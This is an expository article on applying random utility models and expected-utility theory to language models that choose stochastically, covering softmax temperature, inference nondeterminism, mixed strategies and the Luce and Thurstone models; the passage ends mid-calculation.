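# Random utility models and deterministic utility maximisation for neural networks that choose stochastically

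## What does it mean for a neural network to choose at random?

A random utility model is a mathematical description of an agent whose choices vary when it faces the same decision repeatedly. The agent always picks the option with the highest utility, but the utilities have a random part, so which option is highest can change each time. Psychologists and economists built such models for people, who often answer the same question differently on different days. Language models, the neural networks behind chatbots, also vary their answers, and researchers now apply random utility models to them. For instance, *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models* (Buchanan and Foster, 2026) estimates the risk aversion of twelve language models from their choices between investment portfolios.

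In deterministic utility maximisation, the older theory of rational choice, an agent that ranks A above B chooses A every time. The physical process by which a language model "chooses" fits this theory poorly.

### From scores to a choice

A language model reads and writes text in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Each model has a fixed vocabulary, typically of tens or hundreds of thousands of tokens. Given the text so far, the network computes a raw score, called a logit, for every token in the vocabulary. Logits can be negative and need not add up to any fixed total. Hydari and Iqbal (2026) stress in *The Token Not Taken*, a tutorial on why AI systems behave differently from run to run, that this computation contains no random step in an ordinary network. The same text, learned weights and arithmetic yield the same logits. The randomness enters afterwards, in the software that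 uses the logits to choose a token.

That software first applies the softmax, a rule that makes each token's probability proportional to the exponential of its logit divided by a number T. T is the sampling temperature, and whoever runs the model can usually set it. For two options A and B with logits a and b, leaving all other tokens aside, the rule comes to

p(A) = exp(a/T) / (exp(a/T) + exp(b/T)) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(a − b)/T)).

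The second form shows that only the difference between the logits matters. Logits of 102 and 101 produce the same behaviour as logits of 2 and 1.

Take the case of 2 and 1. At temperature 1, exp(2) is about 7.39 and exp(1) about 2.72, so A gets 7.39 out of 10.11, or 73%. Halving the temperature doubles the gap before the exponential acts on it, and doubling the temperature halves the gap:

| Temperature | Gap after dividing by T | Probability of A | Probability of B |
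|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.5 | 62% | 38% |
| 1 | 1 | 73% | 27% |
| 0.5 | 2 | 88% | 12% |
| approaching 0 | grows without limit | 100% | 0% |

The network is the same in every row, and so are its logits.

At a temperature of exactly zero, the formula would require dividing by zero, so most software treats that setting as a special case and takes the token with the highest logit, which is called greedy choice. Hydari and Iqbal note that as the temperature falls towards zero, the softmax keeps splitting the probability equally between two tokens tied for the highest logit, whereas a greedy program usually takes whichever comes first in its internal list every time. A program can therefore choose the same token every time even when another token has an equal logit.

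At temperatures above zero, the program samples its answer by generating a number between 0 and 1. In the example at temperature 1, it outputs A if the number is below 0.73 and B otherwise. The number is pseudo-random, which means that a deterministic algorithm produces it from a starting value called the seed, and the same seed reproduces the same sequence of draws. LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) describes a serving program that lets users attach a seed to each request, so that a sampled answer is the same on a second run. "Random" here means something like "unpredictable to a person who knows the question but not the seed".

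A policy is a rule that gives the probability of each possible action in each situation. When a model must answer A or B, the situation is the prompt (the text given to the model) and the actions are the two letters. For the prompt in the example, the policy assigns a probability of 73% to A and 27% to B.

In practice, the softmax covers the whole vocabulary, so a little probability goes to tokens that are neither A nor B. Buchanan and Foster therefore measure how much probability goes to the offered options before they infer anything about preferences. Many models also now write out a chain of reasoning before they answer. The sampler may then draw thousands of tokens before it reaches the letter, and each draw changes the text that determines the next logits. The model still has some overall probability of ending at A, but one pair of logits is not enough to calculate it, so one has to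 run the model many times and count how often it chooses A.

An option's choice frequency is the share of repeated queries in which the model picks it. Buchanan and Foster read the logits directly from models whose internals can be inspected, and infer them from repeated choices for commercial models whose logits are hidden. Getting from those choices to utilities takes little further work, because the softmax has exactly the form of a well-known random utility model.

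### Utility and expected utility

Utility is a number that measures preference. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice* explains that, as most contemporary decision theorists use the term, an agent's utility for one outcome exceeds its utility for another if and only if the agent prefers the first. Utility in this sense implies nothing about pleasure or happiness. This is partly why the concept looks applicable to a machine. It seems to require only preferences, and preferences seem to require only choices.

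When outcomes are uncertain, the theory ranks actions by expected utility, which is the sum of each possible outcome's utility multiplied by its probability. In the encyclopedia's example, a walker faces a 60% chance of rain. Taking an umbrella keeps the walker dry but encumbered, which has a utility of 5 whatever the weather. Leaving it at home gives a 60% chance of getting wet (utility 0) and a 40% chance of walking dry and unburdened (utility 10). The expected utility of leaving it is 0.6 × 0 + 0.4 × 10 = 4, so the walker should take the umbrella. If the three utilities were instead 4, 2 and 8, the outcomes would keep the same order, but leaving the umbrella would have an expected utility of 0.6 × 2 + 0.4 × 8 = 4.4, against 4 for taking it, so the walker should leave it at home. The sizes of the gaps between utilities therefore matter as well as their order, and anyone who ascribes a utility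 function to a language model in this sense is also ascribing those gaps.

The 60% in this example is a fact about the weather, or the walker's belief about it, whereas the 73% in a policy is the probability of the choice itself. Expected-utility theory allows for the first kind of probability. Under the theory, the walker should take the action with the highest expected utility, or one of them if several tie.

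### Why the same question gets different answers

The sampler is the most obvious source of variation, and an experimenter who controls the temperature can switch it off by setting the temperature to zero. Even then, a model often gives different outputs for the same input.

For *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (September 2025), Thinking Machines Lab sent the request "Tell me about Richard Feynman" to a large Qwen model 1,000 times at temperature zero and got 80 different answers. All 1,000 responses began with the same 102 tokens. They split at the next token, with 992 giving Feynman's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and 8 as "New York City".

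The differences come from rounding. Computers keep a limited number of digits, so the order of an addition can affect its result. If a computer adds 0.1 to 10^20 and then subtracts 10^20, it returns 0, but if it subtracts 10^20 from 10^20 and then adds 0.1, it returns 0.1. A server processes many users' requests together in batches, and the size of a batch, which depends on how busy the server is, affects the order in which the chip adds numbers. When the lab replaced the arithmetic routines with versions whose order of addition does not depend on batch size, all 1,000 answers were identical.

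Yuan, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Give Me FP32 or Give Me Death?*, measured how large this effect can be. They ran four models greedily on twelve hardware set-ups that differed in chip type, number of chips and batch size. With a common 16-bit number format, one small reasoning model's accuracy on a mathematics competition had a standard deviation of about 9 percentage points across the set-ups. With 32-bit numbers, the standard deviation was zero. Yuan and colleagues and Thinking Machines Lab both trace the differences to rounding, but they disagree about part of the mechanism. Yuan and colleagues point to the scheduling of parallel threads, while Thinking Machines Lab argues that thread timing plays no part in ordinary use of these models, since repeating the same multiplication on the same chip gives the same bits every time. Yuan and colleagues add that a rounding error is likely to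 change the chosen token only where the top two tokens are nearly tied.

This probably matters little for a one-letter choice unless the options are close. In one example from Yuan and colleagues, the two leading tokens had probabilities of 49.75% and 43.91% in one run, but in another they were within a hundredth of a percentage point of each other, with the order reversed. The gap between their logits had shifted by about 0.125. If A has a logit of 2 and the other option has a logit of 1, narrowing the gap by that much would not change a greedy choice, and at temperature 1 it would lower A's probability from 73% to about 71%. Long answers are more exposed because they offer thousands of chances for a near-tie, and one changed token affects everything after it. Even so, long answers don't always change. *Inference for Reasoning Models* (2026) reports running one prompt under five batch conditions,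 and only one of them, a batch of eight, departed from the answer the model gave when the prompt was run alone, at token 58. Engineers can remove the problem, but doing so slows the model down. LMSYS reports an average slowdown of about 34% for its deterministic mode.

The remaining source is the experimenter. Researchers seldom ask a question in only one way. They reword it, relabel the options and swap their order, usually for the good reason that they want the quirks of any one version to average out. (A company can also update a model between queries, in which case the experimenter is no longer questioning the same network.)

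### Variation within a prompt and across prompts

A model's choices can look random when they are averaged over different versions of a question, even if it answers each version the same way every time. In *Do Language Models Mix?*, Foster (2026) had language models play a game in which two players each pick one of two actions. One player wins more when the actions match, and the other wins more when they differ. In one version of the game, the payoffs give no reason to favour either action. Foster wrote twelve prompts for this version, varying the letters that named the actions and the order in which they were listed, and gave each prompt to the model 40 times at temperature 1. Google's Gemma 4, playing the role of the player who wants a match and answering without prior reasoning, picked the action called "Top" in 50% of its replies. It chose Top every time in the six prompts that listed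 Top first and never in the six that listed it second. Its choice was therefore not random for any given prompt, and the 50% arose because Foster listed Top first in half of the prompts.

The variance of the pooled answers is the sum of the variation within prompts and the variation across them. If p is the probability of Top under a particular prompt, the first part is the average of p(1 − p) over the prompts, and the second is the variance of p. The total is 0.25 for both a fair coin and Gemma 4, but all of the coin's variance is within prompts and all of Gemma 4's is across them. Qwen3.8, another model in the experiment, chose Top 48.8% of the time overall, but its share under single prompts ranged from 77.5% to 90% when Top came first and from 0% to 22.5% when it came second. Applying the formula to those twelve shares puts a little over half of its variance across prompts and the rest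 within them.

Other studies measure variation from resampling and variation from rewording separately. *Measurement Validity in LLM Cultural Alignment* (2026) tests each model on one fixed wording under ten random seeds, and separately on thirty wordings at temperature zero. *Revealing what benchmark scores hide* (2026) compares the two kinds of variation on factual questions. Qwen-3 8B, a smaller relative of the model above, gave one right and one wrong answer about 6.6% of the time when it answered the same wording twice, and 17.2% of the time when it answered two equivalent wordings. Rewording had a larger effect than resampling in 11 of the 12 combinations of model and test.

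Whether the prompt or repeated sampling accounts for more of the variance in a model's output depends on what is measured. In *Within-Model vs Between-Prompt Variability in Large Language Models for Creative Tasks* (2026), the prompt accounted for 36% of the variance in originality and repeated sampling for about 11%, but for the number of ideas, the prompt accounted for 4% and sampling for 34%. The two contributions therefore have to be measured separately for each task, and can't be worked out from a choice frequency pooled over many prompts.

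In the simplest case, an experimenter asks a model to choose between A and B 100 times, using the same prompt in a fresh conversation each time, at temperature 1. The model picks A 73 times. The margin of error is about nine percentage points either way, but the count closely matches the 73% probability that a network with logits of 2 for A and 1 for B would give to A. The model picked B the other 27 times because the pseudo-random number used for sampling came out above the cut-off. At temperature zero, the same network would have picked A all 100 times, and at temperature 2, about 62 times. Does the model prefer A, and if so, how should we interpret the 27 times it chose B?

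## Why does expected-utility theory allow randomising only at ties?

A model that picks A over B 73 times out of 100 can be maximising expected utility only if it ranks A and B exactly equally. If it ranked A even slightly higher, it would do better by always picking A.

### The expected utility of a mixture

Suppose an agent has n options and picks option i with probability pᵢ. Decision theorists call this a mixture of the options. If uᵢ is the expected utility of option i, the mixture has an expected utility of

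p₁u₁ + p₂u₂ + … + pₙuₙ,

which is an average of the options' utilities, weighted by how likely the agent is to pick each one. Let u\* be the utility of the best option. Because the probabilities add up to 1, the mixture falls short of the best option by

p₁(u\* − u₁) + p₂(u\* − u₂) + … + pₙ(u\* − uₙ).

No option has a utility above u\*, so none of these terms is negative, and the mixture's expected utility cannot exceed u\*. The shortfall is zero only if every option with a positive probability has utility u\*. An agent therefore loses no expected utility by randomising between tied best options, in any proportions, but it does lose some by randomising in any other way.

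For example, if A has a utility of 1 and B a utility of 0, an agent that picks A 73% of the time has an expected utility of 0.73 per choice, 0.27 less than if it always picked A. If B's utility were 0.9, the agent would lose only 0.027 per choice, but always picking A would still be best. The size of the gap affects how much utility the agent loses by picking B, but not how often it should pick A. Under a softmax, by contrast, the probability of picking A rises gradually as the gap between the scores grows.

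### The independence axiom

This calculation relies on a gamble's utility being the average of the utilities of its possible results. John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern, who founded the modern theory in the 1940s, derived this averaging from axioms about preferences. The important one here is the independence axiom, which Dohmen and Gerasimou (2024) state in *Learning to Maximize (Expected) Utility* as a condition on choices between lotteries. For any lotteries p, q and r, and any probability α between 0 and 1, an agent willing to choose p over q must also be willing to choose "p with probability α, otherwise r" over "q with probability α, otherwise r". The usual argument for the axiom is that the two compound lotteries give the same thing whenever r comes up, so only the comparison between p and q should matter.

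The axiom rules out any gain from mixing, without using utility numbers. Suppose the agent is willing to choose A over B, and let p be A, q be B and r be A. The two options are then "A with probability α, otherwise A", which is simply A, and "B with probability α, otherwise A", which is a mixture of the two. By the axiom, the agent must be willing to choose A over the mixture. If the agent ranks A and B equally, swapping p and q while keeping r as A shows that it must also be willing to choose the mixture over A, so every mixture of A and B ranks equally with both.

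Expected-utility theory also assumes that the agent cares only about the overall probabilities of the final outcomes. A 30% chance of rain must count the same whether it comes from the weather alone or from the agent's own coin toss followed by the weather. Some rival theories drop the independence axiom and let an agent strictly prefer a mixture to each of its parts.

### Long sequences of decisions

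An agent that makes many decisions in a row still gains nothing by randomising, as long as it can see everything relevant to its next decision. The standard model of this situation is a Markov decision process, in which the agent observes the full state of its environment at each step and takes an action. The state and the action together determine the reward and the probability of each possible next state. *Learning Without State-Estimation in Partially Observable Markovian Decision Processes* (Singh, Jaakkola and Jordan, 1994) cites the known result that every such process with finitely many states has an optimal policy that is deterministic and depends only on the current state.

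Suppose an optimal policy randomises between two actions in some state. Each action's value is its immediate reward plus the rewards the agent can expect later if it keeps following the policy. The state's value is the average of the two actions' values, so the agent loses nothing by always taking the better action. Repeating this for every state produces a deterministic policy at least as good as the original.

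Montúfar, Ghazi-Zahedi and Ay (2015) prove the result geometrically in *Geometry and Determinism of Optimal Stationary Control*. They describe a policy by the long-run share of time the agent spends in each combination of state and action. The possible sets of shares form a polytope, a shape with flat faces and corners, and the average reward is a linear function on it. A linear function on a polytope always reaches its maximum at a corner, and the corners correspond to deterministic policies. Sometimes the maximum also extends along an edge between two corners, and the policies between those corners randomise but tie with the deterministic ones, earning the same average reward.

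Writing text fits this model if the state is the text so far and the action is the next token. For any reward on the finished text, some deterministic way of choosing tokens is at least as good as any random one.

### Could every split be a tie?

One could accept this and conclude that a model that picks A 73 times and B 27 times ranks them equally. In *Indifference, indecisiveness, experimentation, and stochastic choice*, Ok and Tserenjigmid (2022) make this reading precise. They call an agent's random choices "induced by indifference" if, under some complete and transitive ranking, the options the agent has some chance of picking from each set are exactly the highest-ranked options in that set. Such an agent strictly prefers A to B only if it always picks A over B, so any split between the two means it ranks them equally.

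Suppose an agent picks A over B 60% of the time, and picks A plus one dollar over B 62% of the time. On this reading, both splits are ties, so A and A plus one dollar each tie with B, and therefore with each other. But an agent that wants money would take A plus one dollar over A every time, so the ranking contradicts itself.

Suppose A and B both have a utility of exactly 10 and a dollar adds 0.001. A plus a dollar is then strictly better than B, so an expected-utility maximiser that picked A 60% of the time should now pick A plus a dollar every time. A shift of only two percentage points looks much more like a response to a small change in value than like a broken tie.

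Ok and Tserenjigmid give an example with the same structure. An agent splits 50/50 between x and y, and 50/50 between x and z, but always picks y over z. The two splits cannot both be ties under any complete and transitive ranking.

A defender of the literal reading could reply that a language model never picks anything with a probability of exactly 100%. At any temperature above zero, the softmax gives every token some probability, so the model would occasionally take plain A over A plus one dollar. This removes the contradiction only by making A tie with A plus one dollar, and by the same reasoning with A plus a million dollars. Ok and Tserenjigmid point out that choices in which every option has a positive probability pass their indifference test trivially. The ranking that fits such choices treats all the options as equally good. Donald Davidson and Jacob Marschak had already warned in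 1959 that treating every inconsistency as indifference "would probably make indifference all-pervasive" (quoted by Dohmen and Gerasimou).

Such a ranking also doesn't reflect how often the agent picks each option. Ok and Tserenjigmid describe an agent that picks x over y 99% of the time. They find it more plausible that the agent prefers x and occasionally makes a mistake or changes its mood than that it is indifferent and breaks ties heavily in favour of x.

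When people choose differently from the same menu on different occasions, they are probably sometimes indifferent between the options. Dohmen and Gerasimou had 308 people choose from each of fifteen menus of lotteries five times. About a quarter made all 75 decisions in line with some stable ranking, and about a fifth in line with expected utility. Around half of these consistent people showed at least one indifference between two different lotteries. This makes it reasonable to allow for some ties, but most participants did not fit a stable ranking throughout, even when the analysis allowed for ties.

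### Indecision and experimentation

Ok and Tserenjigmid discuss two other ways an agent with a fixed ranking might choose at random. One is indecision. Expected-utility theory requires complete preferences, meaning that for any two options the agent either prefers one or is indifferent between them. An agent with incomplete preferences cannot compare some pairs of options. It might rule out any option that is clearly worse than another available one and then pick at random from the rest.

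For instance, suppose the agent scores each option on two qualities and prefers one option to another only if it is better on both. Let A score (5, 0), an improved version of A score (6, 1), and B score (0, 5). The improved version beats A on both qualities, but B is worse than either version on the first quality and better on the second, so the agent cannot rank B against either. It can randomise between A and B, randomise between improved A and B, and always choose improved A over A, without contradiction. Ok and Tserenjigmid use this to distinguish indecision from indifference, because a small bonus to one option settles the choice if the agent is indifferent but may not if it is undecided.

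Incomplete preferences handle the one-dollar case, but they don't explain why the frequency went from 60% to 62%, because they determine which options the agent might pick but not how often it picks each one. Indecision also makes randomising permissible without making it better than picking one option and sticking to it. Researchers can look for indecision more directly in people. Dohmen and Gerasimou let participants avoid or delay a choice at a small expected cost. Few did, and mostly when the lotteries were complicated or when none was clearly better than the others.

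The other possibility is experimentation. The agent has a complete ranking and usually picks the best option, but occasionally tries others, the lower-ranked ones less often. A 60/40 split would then mean that the agent prefers A. This reading fits a softmax over fixed scores well, since higher-scored options always get higher probabilities. It is also easier to refute than the indifference reading. If an agent splits evenly between x and y and between x and z, but picks y over z more than half the time, its choices cannot come from experimentation of this kind, even if it sometimes picks every option.

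Experimenting is worthwhile only if the agent can use what it learns. A language model that answers the same question in 100 fresh conversations has the same weights each time and remembers nothing from the earlier ones, so picking B gives it no information it can use later. For an agent that does learn, the value of the information is already part of B's expected utility. If B has the higher expected utility once this is counted, the agent should pick B for certain, and if A does, it should pick A. Sampling can help a model discover better answers during training, which would explain why it randomises but wouldn't show that randomising is the best response to a given question.

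### Mixed strategies in games

Rational players in game theory often randomise, but this is consistent with expected-utility theory because they do so only between actions with equal expected utility. In the matching game that Foster gave to language models, call the player who wants a match the first player. Suppose a win is worth 1 and a loss 0, and the second player picks Top with probability q. The first player's expected utility is q from Top and 1 − q from Bottom. If q is 0.6, Top is better and the first player should always pick it. The two actions are equally good only if q is exactly 0.5.

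The game has only one equilibrium, meaning a pair of strategies where neither player can gain by changing only their own. In it, both players choose 50/50. The two options are therefore tied for each player, who would do just as well by always picking Top, as long as the other kept playing 50/50. Players randomise because an opponent could exploit a fixed choice. If the first player always picked Top and the second found out, the second would always pick Bottom and win.

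Randomising can be strictly better when the opponent can predict a player's policy and respond to it. In the matching game, a player whose policy is known can guarantee a 50% win rate by randomising equally, but gets 0% with any deterministic policy. The calculation for mixtures does not cover this case because it treats each option's utility as fixed, whereas here the utility of Top depends on how likely the player is to pick it.

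### The absent-minded driver

Randomising can also be strictly best with no opponent. The standard example comes from Piccione and Rubinstein's *On the Interpretation of Decision Problems with Imperfect Recall* (1997). Before setting off, a man plans his drive home along a highway with two exits. The first exit leads to a disastrous area (payoff 0), and the second leads home (payoff 4). If he passes both, he spends the night at a motel (payoff 1). The exits look the same to him, and when he reaches one he cannot remember whether he has already passed the other.

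Without randomising, he must do the same thing at both intersections, so he can never get home. Always exiting gives him 0 and always continuing gives him 1.

Suppose instead that he continues with probability p at each intersection, deciding afresh each time. He takes the first exit with probability 1 − p, gets home with probability p(1 − p), and reaches the motel with probability p². His expected payoff is

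0 × (1 − p) + 4p(1 − p) + 1 × p² = 4p − 3p².

The slope of this function is 4 − 6p, which is zero at p = 2/3, where the payoff is 4/3.

| Probability of continuing | First exit (0) | Home (4) | Motel (1) | Expected payoff |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1/2 | 1/2 | 1/4 | 1/4 | 1.25 |
| 2/3 | 1/3 | 2/9 | 4/9 | 1.33 |
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |

The p² term makes this possible. The same probability applies twice on one journey, so the expected payoff is not a weighted average of the payoffs from the two deterministic plans. The timing of the randomisation also matters. If he tossed a coin in the bar to choose between always exiting and always continuing, his expected payoff would be 0.5, which is worse than always continuing. Piccione and Rubinstein note that choosing at random between complete plans at the outset can never beat the best of those plans, however bad the agent's memory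 is.

Piccione and Rubinstein, following a 1957 result by John Isbell, prove that randomising can be strictly best only for an agent that can face the same situation twice in one run without being able to tell the two occasions apart. They call this absentmindedness. An agent that forgets some fact it learned earlier, but never confuses two of its own decisions in this way, always has a deterministic plan that does at least as well as any random one.

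Piccione and Rubinstein also describe what they see as a paradox. If the driver follows the 2/3 plan, he always reaches the first intersection and reaches the second two-thirds of the time, so on arriving at an intersection he should think there is a 3/5 chance it is the first. Given that belief, if he could choose a new probability for the rest of the trip, he would continue with probability 1/3 instead of 2/3. He would want to abandon his plan despite having learned nothing unexpected. Aumann, Hart and Perry (1997), in *The Absent-Minded Driver*, reply that the considerations at the planning stage differ from those at the intersection, but that careful analysis reveals no inconsistency.

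The dispute is about how the driver should reason on the road, and it doesn't affect the calculation he makes in the bar. In one analysis that Piccione and Rubinstein offer, exiting and continuing are again tied. At an intersection, the driver assumes that he will continue with probability 2/3 if he faces the choice again. Exiting then has an expected payoff of 3/5 × 0 + 2/5 × 4 = 8/5. Continuing gives 3/5 × (1/3 × 4 + 2/3 × 1) + 2/5 × 1, which is also 8/5. As in the matching game, the randomised policy is strictly better than any deterministic one, but the driver is indifferent when he acts.

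### Agents that cannot see or remember everything

Randomising can also help artificial agents with no memory. In a partially observable Markov decision process, the agent's observation may not reveal the full state. A memoryless policy bases each action on the current observation alone. Singh and colleagues construct a case with two states that look identical. In each state, one action earns R and moves the agent to the other state, while the other action loses R and leaves it in place. The action that earns R is different in the two states. An agent that always takes the same action earns R at most once and then loses R at every later step. If it picks each action with probability 1/2 at every step, it breaks even on average. If it alternates between the actions, it earns R at every step after at most one loss, but it has to remember its last action.

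Montúfar and colleagues describe a maze where two cells look the same, but the agent should go east from one and west from the other. An agent with a deterministic memoryless policy loops forever without reaching the reward, but one that chooses randomly between east and west eventually gets there. In both examples the agent keeps coming back to situations it can't tell apart, like the driver at the intersections.

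Randomising helps here only because it makes up for missing information. *The Geometry of Memoryless Stochastic Policy Optimization in Infinite-Horizon POMDPs* (2021) proves that an agent without memory loses nothing by acting deterministically on every observation that comes from only one state. *The Computational Complexity of Single-Player Imperfect-Recall Games* (2023) points out that an agent that remembers everything it has seen and done never does better by randomising, even when it can't observe the full state. It is less clear how much randomising helps memoryless agents in practice. According to *Memoryless Policy Iteration for Episodic POMDPs* (2025), researchers have reported gains in several settings, but more recent experiments cast doubt on how general those gains are.

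Engineers may have good reasons to build AI systems that forget. *Decision Making under Imperfect Recall* (2026) gives the example of a medical system that looks for suitable blood donors and deletes what it knows about the patients it rejects. *Imperfect-Recall Games* (2024) gives the example of distributed systems, in which one part has to act before it learns what another part has done.

### What this means for a one-off question

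When an experimenter asks a language model to choose between A and B, there is usually no opponent, so the argument from games applies only if the prompt describes a game or somebody is trying to predict the model's answers. Within a single conversation, the model also has access to the whole text, including the tokens it has already produced, so it is not in the same position as the agent in the maze.

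Absentmindedness is a better candidate. When a model gets the same prompt in 100 fresh conversations, nothing in its input distinguishes them, and the same policy produces every answer. Piccione and Rubinstein mention an interpretation of imperfect recall, due to Isbell, that is quite close to this. It treats the decision maker as an organisation whose many members share the same interests and act separately on simple instructions.

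If the value of each answer doesn't depend on the others, the expected total over 100 conversations is 100 × (p × u(A) + (1 − p) × u(B)), where p is the probability of picking A. This is linear in p, so always giving the better answer is still best. Randomising helps only if the value of one answer depends on the others. Suppose two copies of a model suggest restaurant A or B to two friends, and the outcome is worth 1 if the suggestions differ and 0 if they match. If each copy independently picks A with probability p, the expected value is 2p(1 − p). Any deterministic policy gets 0, while choosing 50/50 gets 0.5.

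A question such as "Would you rather have A or B?" contains no such dependence, so anyone using this defence has to add it and also explain the particular probability. In the driver's case, the payoffs of 0, 4 and 1 make 2/3 the best probability, and in the restaurant case it is 1/2. The 73% in the language-model example depends on the sampling temperature, which the person running the model can change without changing what A and B are worth.

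## How do the Luce and Thurstone models turn choice frequencies into utilities?

If an agent picks A 73 times out of 100, a researcher who ascribes fixed utilities to it has to add something to expected-utility theory to explain the other 27 choices. Researchers usually add a random term, or noise, to each option's utility. Long before language models, Davidson and Marschak (1958) remarked in *Experimental Tests of a Stochastic Decision Theory* that most economic theory neglected the inconsistency of people's choices.

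### Why a ranking needs a noise model

Statisticians compare explanations by their likelihood, the probability each one gives to the observed data. A ranking that puts A strictly above B gives every choice of B a probability of zero, so a single B among the 100 answers rules it out. A single A rules out the opposite ranking in the same way. Both rankings therefore have a likelihood of zero even if the agent picked A 99 times and B once, so likelihood can't separate them. Only a tie between A and B allows both answers, but it doesn't explain their frequencies.

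A ranking also discards information. Suppose an agent picks A over B 51% of the time and C over D 99% of the time. The second preference seems much stronger, but a ranking based on majority choices would only record that A is above B and C is above D.

Random utility models use this difference. They give option i a utility of

Uᵢ = uᵢ + εᵢ,

where uᵢ is fixed and εᵢ is a random number drawn afresh on each occasion. The agent picks the option with the highest total. If A's fixed utility is far above B's, the noise rarely reverses their order, and if the two are close, it reverses them often. The frequency of reversals therefore measures the gap between the fixed utilities relative to the size of the noise. To turn a frequency into a number, one has to assume a particular distribution for the noise, and the Thurstone and Luce models make different assumptions.

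### Thurstone's normal noise

The psychologist Louis Thurstone's 1927 paper *A Law of Comparative Judgment* proposed a way to measure how people perceive qualities such as the heaviness of weights or the excellence of handwriting. Because an observer judges the same pair differently on different occasions, Thurstone concluded that the impression each specimen makes fluctuates, and that the observer picks whichever specimen makes the stronger impression at that moment.

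Thurstone gave each option's impressions a normal distribution, the familiar bell curve, with its own mean μ and standard deviation σ. If the fluctuations of A and B are independent, the difference between them is also normal, with mean μ(A) − μ(B) and variance σ(A)² + σ(B)². The observer picks A when this difference is positive, so

P(A over B) = Φ((μ(A) − μ(B)) / √(σ(A)² + σ(B)²)).

Here Φ(x) is the probability that a normal variable with mean 0 and standard deviation 1 falls below x. Thurstone's full formula also allows for correlated fluctuations by subtracting 2rσ(A)σ(B) under the square root, where r is their correlation.

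Unequal variances can change choice frequencies considerably. If A has a mean of 1, B has a mean of 0, and both have a standard deviation of 1, the observer picks A 76% of the time. If B's standard deviation alone rises to 3, perhaps because B is ambiguous, the observer picks A only 62% of the time.

One frequency cannot reveal two means and two standard deviations. Thurstone counted the unknowns. With the full formula and one correlation shared by all pairs, a researcher needs at least five options, which give ten pairwise frequencies for nine unknowns. With no correlation, four options are enough. In his simplest version, which he called Case V, every option has the same standard deviation σ, and the formula becomes

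P(A over B) = Φ((μ(A) − μ(B)) / (σ√2)).

The advantage of Case V is that a single choice frequency determines the gap between two means, in units of σ. But Thurstone recommended it only for "rather coarse scaling", and in *Stimulus Dispersions in the Method of Constant Stimuli* he later described a criterion for deciding whether a set of data permits it.

Thurstone regarded the psychological scale as "at best an artificial construct" and spaced it so that the impressions of an option would be normally distributed. He thought that experiments could still show the normal distribution to be a bad choice, because a spacing that makes one option's impressions normal might not make its neighbours' impressions normal. He suggested that other researchers try other distributions.

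### Luce's choice axiom

In 1959 R. Duncan Luce, also a psychologist, proposed a rule for the choice probabilities themselves, without assuming anything about hidden impressions. *The relationship between Luce's Choice Axiom, Thurstone's Theory of Comparative Judgment* (Yellott, 1977) sets out the rule and its consequences.

Let P(i, C) be the probability that the agent picks option i from a full menu C. Luce's choice axiom requires that for any smaller menu S that contains i,

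P(i, S) = P(i, C) / (the sum of P(j, C) over all options j in S).

In Luce's model, if the experimenter removes some options, the probabilities of the remaining ones all grow by the same factor so that they add up to 1. An agent that picks A, B and C with probabilities of 50%, 30% and 20% must pick A 62.5% of the time when C is gone, because 50/80 is 0.625.

The axiom makes it possible to give each option a fixed positive value v. Simply let v(i) be the probability of picking i from the full menu. The axiom then gives, for every menu S,

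P(i, S) = v(i) / (the sum of v(j) over S).

These values are unique except for their unit. Suppose a second set of values w fits the same choices. In a choice between i and j, the odds of picking i are v(i)/v(j) under the first set and w(i)/w(j) under the second. Both ratios must equal the observed odds, so every w is the same multiple of the corresponding v. A scale with this property is called a ratio scale. Length is also measured on a ratio scale, so a table twice as long as another in metres is also twice as long in feet.

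Taking u(i) = ln v(i), the natural logarithm of the value, turns the formula into a softmax:

P(i, S) = exp(u(i)) / (the sum of exp(u(j)) over S).

Multiplying every v by a constant adds a constant to every u, so only differences in u are meaningful. The same is true of a network's logits. Economists call the formula multinomial logit, and with two options it is the Bradley–Terry model. Koyejo's Stanford lecture slides, *Human Preference Models*, describe Bradley–Terry and its extension to whole rankings as the standard models in machine learning from preferences.

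### Which noise produces a softmax?

Luce derived his formula from an axiom that doesn't involve noise, but it also follows from random utilities if the noise has a Gumbel distribution instead of a normal one. A standard Gumbel variable falls below x with probability exp(−exp(−x)). Its distribution peaks at 0, has a standard deviation of about 1.28, and has a longer tail on the right.

The proof treats the choice as a race. Let Y be an exponentially distributed waiting time that exceeds t with probability exp(−t). Then −ln Y is below x exactly when Y is above exp(−x), which has probability exp(−exp(−x)), so −ln Y is Gumbel noise.

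Now write each option's noise as εᵢ = −ln Yᵢ, with an independent Yᵢ for each option, and let vᵢ = exp(uᵢ). The total utility is

Uᵢ = ln vᵢ − ln Yᵢ = −ln(Yᵢ/vᵢ).

The option with the highest utility is thus the one with the smallest Yᵢ/vᵢ. One can think of Yᵢ/vᵢ as the time at which option i's alarm clock rings. It rings later than t with probability exp(−vᵢt), so options with a larger v tend to ring sooner. For option i to win, its clock must ring at some time t while all the others are still silent. Adding up this probability over all possible times gives

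P(i wins) = ∫ vᵢ exp(−vᵢt) × (the product of exp(−vⱼt) over the other options j) dt = vᵢ ∫ exp(−Vt) dt = vᵢ/V,

where V is the sum of all the v's and t runs from zero to infinity. This is Luce's formula, and because vᵢ = exp(uᵢ), it is also the softmax of the u's.

Yellott credits the result to Holman and Marley. The economist Daniel McFadden showed the converse. His survey *Quantal Choice Analysis* (1976) states that independent noise with the same distribution for every option produces Luce's formula only if that distribution is Gumbel (which he calls Weibull). Yellott proved this independently and later strengthened the result. He also showed that some other distributions give the same probabilities for choices between pairs, but only the Gumbel distribution matches Luce's formula when menus of three are included as well.

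A random utility model can fit choices without describing the mechanism that produced them. One program could sample a token by dividing each logit by the temperature, adding Gumbel noise, and taking the highest total. Another could compare a single random number with the softmax probabilities, as in the earlier example. Both programs would choose any given token with the same probability, so nobody who saw only their choices could tell which one had drawn "random utilities".

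### From 73% to a utility difference

Both models can be run backwards. In the Luce model, the utility gap is the natural logarithm of the odds. An agent that picks A 73% of the time has odds of 0.73/0.27, or about 2.70, so

u(A) − u(B) = ln 2.70 ≈ 1.0.

The Luce model has thus recovered the gap between the logits of 2 and 1 in the earlier example.

In Thurstone's Case V, the researcher looks for the number below which a standard normal variable falls 73% of the time. It is about 0.613. If the noise on each option has a variance of 1, multiplying by √2 gives

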